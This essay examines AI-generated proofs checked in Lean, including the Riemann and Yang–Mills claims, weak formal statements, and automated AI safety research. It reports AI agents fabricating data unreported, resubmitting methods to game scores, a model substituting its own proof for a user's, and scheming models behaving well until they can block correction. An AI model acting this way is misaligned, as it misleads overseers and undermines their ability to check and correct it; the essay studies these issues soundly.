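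In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written about OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a practical reason for wanting human understanding. He argues that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas, they could use them to do other things, some of them useful outside mathematics. Aaronson notes that this work could also be handed over to AI models, so this reason gets weaker as models become better at applying their own ideas. The medallists value the understanding itself, so their reason does not weaken as models improve.

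Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this amounts to an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Most mathematicians already rely on published theorems whose proofs they have never read, but they can usually find someone who has read them.

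Whether the proof achieved its goal therefore depends on whose goal we mean. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the mathematician Mark Braverman says that anyone who proved a difficult theorem once had little need to worry about whether it would be significant, but that this is no longer true. Some of his colleagues want understanding, while others care more about competition, enjoyment or applications, and he thinks the community has to decide how to weigh these aims.

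Rewarding people for understanding a proof would also require a way to measure that understanding. The economist Robin Hanson suggested rewarding people who fill in the missing understanding of theorems that AI has proved, then withdrew the idea within hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as saying that mathematics "has coordinated heavily around evaluating proofs" and has few ways to agree on anything else. DeMillo and Lipton propose a test that could work: the producer of a proof sends someone to a meeting of mathematicians to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. A speaker who had not understood the proof would probably struggle, but the audience would need enough expertise to notice, and their verdict would be far less reliable than that of the proof-checking kernel.

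Lean's checkers don't measure whether people can understand a proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two rewritten versions of the proof, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000 lines with explanations for people. Both passed when Sutherland checked them, as the 17-million-line original had. The three versions would be very different for a mathematician trying to learn the argument, but training a model only on whether its proofs pass would not reward it for writing the readable one over the others.

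Mathematicians have started to work out the argument for themselves. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps. The first and hardest shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum past that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, under which any zero with a real part below 1/2 would have a partner with a real part above 1/2. The second step rules out such partners, so the remaining zeros must have a real part of exactly 1/2.

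Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI models from three companies, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes its progress. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

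## Yang–Mills existence: is the theorem proved the one announced?

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Unlike Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had to match a one-line statement that experts had already vetted, this proof had no agreed formal statement to match. OpenAI didn't publish it at first but sent it to the Nobel laureate physicist David Gross, who formed a committee of five to check it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question was whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced.

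*Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), describes the members. Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous, and Michael Douglas has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically skilled physicists with less direct connection to it. The blogger had not expected AI to solve the problem soon, because it seemed partly social. Specialists disagreed about which assumptions a solution could make, so someone would have to persuade them that one approach solved the problem.

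### What a test of existence demands

In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that, in different versions, describes electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists apply it through well-tested approximations and simulations. But nobody had proved that anything satisfies the exact description, and some descriptions fit nothing, such as "the smallest positive fraction". One of the Millennium Prize problems requires a proof that the theory exists, and also that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, a property called the mass gap.

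To prove existence, one constructs a mathematical object and shows that it has the right properties. Some of these are required of any quantum field theory. For example, the laws must be the same for all observers moving at constant speed, energy must have a lowest value, and measurements too far apart for light to travel between them must not affect each other.

These general properties are not enough, because a theory of particles that never interact has them too. In March 2026 the mathematical physicist Peter Woit pointed out in *Formalization of QFT?* that a well-studied way of constructing simpler field theories gives only non-interacting theories in four dimensions. So a test must also check that the theory is Yang–Mills. The official description of the prize problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, does this partly by requiring the theory to agree with physicists' established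 calculations at very short distances.

OpenAI supplied a formal theorem as the test of its claim. The committee found it "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, wrote stronger tests, and found that the submission passed them. Its short statement doesn't describe the weakness, but an audit of a public collection of formal statements, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, shows what one can look like. That collection's Yang–Mills statement had several gaps:

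- It recorded the field and its strength separately, although the first should determine the second. This is like recording a car's position and speed without requiring the speed to be the rate at which the position changes.
- It left out the operation through which the carriers of a nuclear force act on one another.
- It allowed the symmetries of relativity to be any group at all, with no connection to the theory's energy.

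A two-dimensional toy model could have satisfied the existence requirement. Lean would have correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true. The maintainers now mark the statement as incomplete and tell people not to use it as a target.

OpenAI's proof evidently didn't depend on the weakness in its test, since it also passed the stronger tests. A developer couldn't count on this in training. If a model could write its own formal statements and earned a reward for every proof that compiled, it would earn the reward more often with weaker statements because they are easier to prove.

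The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction is based. Lean doesn't check attribution, so a proof that uses someone's idea without acknowledgement still compiles. The omission doesn't weaken the theorem, but people who ask for a publishable proof presumably also want it to credit earlier work honestly. Only someone who knows the literature can judge whether it does.

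### Statements that are false, weak or empty

Buzzard's post on Xena gives a simple example of a faulty formal statement, meant to be Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement shows only that it is well formed.

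This mistake is fairly safe, because no sound checker will accept a proof of a false statement, and someone will eventually investigate why the proofs fail. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded zero but allowed only exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century, so a model could prove it easily, and Lean's output would look the same as for the full theorem.

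The audit of the Millennium Prize statements found errors that made some of them impossible to prove and others too easy. Until September 2026, the Yang–Mills statement also contained a contradictory requirement, so no theory could have met it. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, was trivially true because a slip in the definitions meant that none of the shapes it covered had any points. Another slip put every problem into the class NP, including problems that no program can solve, so it would have been easy to prove that P and NP differ without learning anything about the real question.

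A theorem's name does not guarantee that the announced result has been proved. In July 2025, Washburn (2025) asked for comments in *New Member* on 9,250 lines of Lean whose final theorem was called "yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap". The code was based on four constants from Washburn's personal framework, Recognition Science. Washburn said it had no added axioms or unfinished steps, but the Yang–Mills problem remained open.

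### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts prove formally

The same question arises repeatedly in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contains 722 manuscripts across seventeen branches of mathematics. The release divided mathematicians. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, who became famous for identities nobody had asked for.

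Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

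OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so this is not evidence of deception. Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal versions were complete. But a reader of a paper published with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

For the other results, someone still has to compare the statements. A Lean expert can usually do this easily, but not when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. For example, the company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of most of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern.

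| Theorem | What a person must check to know what it says |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line, which uses definitions already vetted in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture, in a newer formal version (no proof yet) | Possibly more than 10,000 lines |

Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof in code is the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. This makes some sense, though it sounds circular. If a definition had accidentally described a different group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, the classification would be false, and no proof could exist. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition loose enough to cover extra groups, because the theorem would still be true, only weaker.

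### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. OpenAI has also published a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start smooth and at rest and develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a further 17 hours to put the argument into Lean and check it. In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

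*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean proof and finds that they differ. The written proof contains the claim that m derivatives of a solution can be controlled using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The Lean proof uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result. An estimate of the effect of pressure also has a different form in Lean and is proved by a substantially different argument.

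Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion without the stronger estimate. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that mathematicians still have to referee the written proof because Lean has not checked it. Seven specialists in formal proof reach a similar view in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They have little doubt that the result is correct, but they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They report that many of the written versions in OpenAI's October release also differ from the formal ones.

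A small example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how a wrong proof can end up beside a correct Lean one. They claimed that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and gave a bad proof, which factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean code that would compile. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The inequality is true, but the Lean proof is not a translation of the one they supplied.

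This behaviour helps a user who wants to know whether the inequality holds, but it misleads one who wants to know whether their argument works. A reward for code that compiles would be the same in both cases. If the written argument is wrong, the reward even encourages the model to replace it with a different one.

A correct formal proof shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one kind of failure in the written proof, that it argues for a false theorem. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one. But the formal proof can't show which of the written proof's intermediate results a reader may trust, and that matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the argument. Bastounis and colleagues add that incorrect written proofs could also harm future AI models that learn from them.

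### Why no perfect translator exists

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic translation into Lean. They imagine a textbook with a list of polynomials, numbered by e, that have whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

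The remark is school-level algebra, but it makes sense only if n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n. No n fits the definition, so a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it.

Lean could still accept a careless translation of the passage. Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code would set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would confirm that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. Nothing in the result would show that the textbook's n does not exist.

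A translator that is always right must therefore determine whether n exists for any polynomial on the list. The proof shows that this is impossible when k is at least 9. It builds on the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no program can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution. The translator's task is harder still, because even a machine that could tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, which no program can do, could not perform it. Bastounis and colleagues then add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, which makes the fuller versions harder without limit. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem at a finite level of the hierarchy they use.

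The theorem is about a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a statement that none is possible, and must never be wrong on any input. It doesn't apply to a translator that may reply "I don't know", or to one that only has to work on the statements mathematicians actually write. In practice, an author who defines a number usually has to show that it exists, and a translator could require that proof. A human translator would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the mathematics. The result is a good reason not to expect a program that certifies every translation, but we can infer little from it about how often a good translator will be wrong, and the committee was still able to settle one statement.

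Past results are a better guide to that rate, and some are poor. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI models did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a Lean user then examined one book, for which Meta had reported success on 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. The example concerns one book and systems that are now several months old, but it shows that AI judges can fail badly at this task.

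AI models can also help find such errors. In the Navier–Stokes case, GPT-6 Astra found each of the two differences in a little over three minutes when Bastounis and colleagues told it where to look. Confirming them by hand was slow because it required reading both proofs closely.

### The same problem in code

When a model writes software, the specification or the tests serve as the formal statement. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean could certify that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

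DeMillo and Lipton, who together with Perlis criticized attempts to verify programs in 1979, name specification as one of three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. The Yang–Mills case supports their view that specification is an important problem, but not that it is fatal. OpenAI's test was too weak, but the experts who noticed could repair it without understanding every step of the proof.

Software specifications are often harder to check because there is less to compare them with. The committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A company ordering a booking system has only its staff's partly formed ideas of what they want, and may not discover a missing requirement until a customer runs into it. Rajan's audit found that ordinary unit tests are even weaker.

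Mathematicians have begun to test the statement itself, a practice borrowed from programmers. The maintainers of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* now want every change to a statement to come with a small program showing that the new version can't be trivially proved or refuted. They also keep programs that demonstrate past loopholes, each of which should stop compiling once someone closes its loophole. Trying a = b = c = 0 would have exposed the error in the misstated Fermat theorem. For the sorting function, a developer could write several deliberately wrong versions, including the one that returns an empty list, and check that the specification rejects them all. These checks catch only errors that somebody has thought of, but they are much easier to read than a proof.

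### How much people still have to check

People can now know that a theorem is true without following 17 million lines of argument, but they still need to read the statement and every new definition it uses, and consider how an unwanted object could satisfy them. This takes expertise in the subject as well as in Lean. A programmer could confirm that the Yang–Mills code compiles but would probably not notice that a test admits the wrong theory.

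This checking can still take a lot of work. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions with the standard ones and the formal version with the informal one. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that they announced the release of the Lean proof on 9 November, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The written version had to wait. It runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. Even if each of the 290 statements in the October release took only half a day to check, one expert would need 145 working days.

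In mathematics, checking definitions should take less work as libraries grow, because later theorems can reuse definitions that experts have already checked. A software specification is often particular to one project, so earlier checking helps less.

Whether to publish before anyone has done this work is a separate question. The committee annoyed many people by withholding the proof, and it later argued that the weak test and the missing credit justified a short delay. It also accepted that the physics community should decide such policies, and that the committee should not hold back material in the meantime. On 25 November it released everything else OpenAI had sent, marking each item as unassessed.

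## Safety research done by AI: evidence no one can fully check

The Yang–Mills committee found a weak test, wrote stronger ones and used a program to check whether the proof passed. Nobody can do the same for the claim that a model is safe to deploy, because no one knows how to state that claim in Lean. Researchers have to use experiments to infer whether a model is safe, and AI agents now run some of those experiments. If people misjudge the results, they may deploy a misaligned model.

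In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research done by AI agents could convince readers that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

### A chain of assessments

The plan they examine starts with agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. Developers first confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people study the next, slightly more capable generation. If the results look good enough, developers deploy that generation, and it helps study the next one. People hand over more of the work at each stage.

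Each stage produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. It may be a long report or just one person's judgement. The estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1 per cent chance of scheming actually schemes. Safety assessors cannot check their calibration the way weather forecasters do, against thousands of days, because they will never have even a hundred comparable models.

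Mistakes can also accumulate along the chain. If each of ten assessments independently had a 2 per cent chance of clearing a generation that was scheming, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on errors that nobody notices. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents could sabotage the research, or people could fail to find a way to align the next generation, but would at least know that they had failed. Unnoticed errors can enter through two fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The first is judging how much evidence a good result on a proxy, such as an honesty test, provides about real behaviour. Researchers measure proxies because they can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. The second task is combining many such results into one estimate.

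Even work that looks well-defined involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret and present the results.

### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI agent's mistakes in safety research harder to catch than human researchers' mistakes. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

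The best-supported reason is that training a model on people's approval tends to leave in place the errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues found this with short stories and programs, but nobody seems to have tested it with research papers.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. In a hypothetical example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports real mistakes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave two open-source systems that write whole machine-learning papers an invented task, which the underlying models could not have seen in training. The systems sometimes picked benchmarks because they came first in a list. They also made up their own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. Some of their faults were ones people also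 have, such as favouring experiments that did well on the final test even when earlier results were weak.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these faults. It was right 51 per cent of the time when it read only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74 per cent when it could also read the logs and code. The researchers found no sign that the systems had misused metrics deliberately, so this is fairly direct evidence that errors can get past a reviewer without sabotage. But the reviewer was an AI model from 2025, and a human expert might have done better.

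The third reason is the volume of research. One Anthropic study, discussed below, has already produced 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could rerun. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that volume hides complicated links between results, but this is less clear. Their fourth reason is that people may be unable to follow the arguments. Mathematics now has examples of this, although Lean could check the Riemann proof. Their paper gives no example from safety research.

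The last reason is that AI research may be more correlated than human research, because agents share training data, training methods and often weights. This correlation could ruin an assessment even if every study in it were sound.

### Ten studies, one assumption

Suppose a safe model always passes a kind of study and an unsafe one passes half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten passes in independent studies multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1 per cent.

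Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that this theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the studies show nothing, because an unsafe model passes them as easily as a safe one. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The ten passes therefore multiply the odds that the model is safe by only 1/0.101, or about 10, which leaves about a 9 per cent chance that it is unsafe.

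| Evidence | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1,024 |
| Ten studies sharing an assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong | 10 |
| A hundred studies sharing that assumption | 10 |
| Five studies on one such assumption, five on another unrelated one | 61 |
| Ten studies sharing an assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong | 91 |

Ninety more studies of the same kind add almost nothing, while work that makes the shared assumption more certain can raise the factor from 10 to 91. A developer with thousands of agents could easily assign them to the ninety studies instead.

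*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the same point about the risks of particle physics experiments. A risk assessment's estimate of the probability of a disaster holds only if its main argument is correct. If that argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the actual risk could be much higher than a calculated risk of one in a billion.

The calculation is easy once someone has noticed the shared assumption. Reviewers can see that two papers use the same technique, but they may not know that the agents who wrote them picked up the same bias from the same reward model. The links between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice. Debate can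 settle one disputed step, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols don't handle such overlapping uncertainties.

### How often models share a mistake

In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the authors tested 15 open models on true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

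p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, the share that both accept is 4 per cent when their errors are independent and 8.8 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Pairing models from different families hardly helped. In one set of tests, which used verdicts read from the models' internal activations, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. Improving the models' accuracy would help more than increasing their variety.

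Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some errors without using an answer key. They used pairs of opposite sentences, such as one that puts 61 below 72 and one that puts it above. If two models accept both sentences, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false sentence, the method can't distinguish their agreement from agreement on the true one. It is least able to detect shared errors in models that never contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use as reviewers.

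Kohli repeated the test of nine AI judges on two more sets of questions, and the panel was again worth between two and three independent votes. This time the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 points on one set and 2.5 on the other. The problem may get worse as models improve, since both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

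These experiments all used short questions. They show that models share errors, but not that errors would be more correlated across a body of AI research than across a human one. Human researchers also share errors, because they read the same journals and follow the same fashions, as the physicists who believed in the aether did.

### The case for starting with experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. In what he calls normal science, people run experiments, interpret them and test the predictions that follow. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think about arguments and discuss them. People have a good record of judging normal science and a fairly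 weak one of judging conceptual research.

Much safety research is normal science, so Carlsmith expects that people can check it well enough to begin automating it. Researchers can quickly run and repeat experiments on an AI model. AI agents also need only match the best human experts, whose work other experts already judge. Commercial incentives may also help, because companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

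Once this part of the work is automated, agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods and on what happens inside models. Carlsmith hopes the results would also help people judge the conceptual research.

He acknowledges that people often have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, but may not have good reason to think this of an AI model. He also accepts that even the first safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much help from AI.

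Bowkis and colleagues would challenge Carlsmith on this point. If agents can run thousands of sound experiments, the person combining the results has more hidden links between them to find, so combining them becomes harder. Carlsmith's argument is a good reason to let agents run experiments that people can check, but a much weaker reason to trust the overall assessment based on them.

### Ten alignment failures

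The largest test of this kind of research so far comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small open models to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented claims and hidden uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

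(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For deception, the agents' methods averaged 85 per cent over several runs, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 per cent. A total of 28 researchers took part and had up to eight hours for each idea. The comparison favours the agents because people submitted each idea without seeing its score, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

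For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than no training in Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This fits an earlier finding by Anthropic that training on situations close to a test lowered misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Such training is risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

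The checks were not fully independent of each other. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed them for rule-breaking and later looked for cheating. Another Claude model both conducted and judged the Petri conversations. The review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The count would miss any cheating that neither the agents nor the reviewing model could recognise.

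The agents also converged on the same ideas. When working on flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique. When the researchers stopped agents from reading each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though this was a single run. Sharing results therefore appears to make agents more productive, but it may also make their research less independent.

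An appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores for following exact instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The rule for rejecting harmful methods would have caught only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points, so every method passed. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but almost certainly not all ten.

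Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But here the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so the score was no longer an independent check.

### What a better score means

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than people's open-ended judgement, to test whether a method works. That answers Bowkis and colleagues' concern for this narrow task. But people still chose the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 responses from each candidate, and someone has to decide what a better score implies about a model in use.

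Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that most benchmarks support claims only about how a model responds to fixed inputs. How it behaves in use also depends on the instructions and tools around it and on who uses it. For example, one hospital might pass a doctor's question about a drug straight to a model, while another has the same model ask about the patient's allergies first. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two setups.

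Two trained coders examined 16 widely used benchmarks and found that none scored whether the model helps users check its answer, for example by citing sources or pointing out what it is unsure of. This help may matter most to people who can't judge the work themselves. In a separate test on three models, a prompt asking for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33.

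The audit shares only one benchmark with Anthropic's study, the instruction-following test, which Chen and colleagues used to measure capability, so it doesn't show that their safety benchmarks have the same gap. Their tests for hidden uncertainty come closer to what Vishwarupe and colleagues want, since a model's expressed doubt shows the user where to look. The Petri conversations also go beyond single responses. But neither the tests nor the conversations measure whether a real user catches more mistakes.

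The results therefore support the claim that this training reduced these ten behaviours in these tests, but an overall safety assessment must also cover behaviour that may have no benchmark yet. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive further extensive training.

### When correction comes too late

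Science has usually survived poor judgement because later work exposes it. This happens faster in physics, where experiments can settle many questions, than in psychology. It happens in AI development too, as when Anthropic found the training tasks that had taught its models to guess passwords. That mistake was visible and the damage was small, so there was time to fix it.

If deployment is the first real test of an assessment, the model could do irreversible harm before anyone discovers that the assessment was wrong. A scheming model might also behave well until it could prevent people from correcting it. An error can do lasting but less visible damage if it gets into the methods of later research. People currently invent measures such as PGR, and agents optimise for them. If agents start inventing the measures too, a flaw in one could affect every later study that relies on it.

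Carlsmith would reply that researchers can expose many errors earlier by experimenting on models too weak to do serious harm. That works if stronger models fail in similar ways. Bowkis and colleagues doubt we can count on this, because current models are easy to catch when they state their intentions in their written reasoning, as they often do, and future models may stop doing so.

Developers could at least measure how much reviewers miss before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group of agents hide errors in research papers while people, with AI help, try to find them. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people have solved since the agents' training ended, so that the right conclusion is known. If reviewers missed a third of the planted errors, developers would have a reason to distrust a clean review. A low miss rate would be a weaker reason to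 trust one, because planted errors may be easier to find than those left over after training on human approval.
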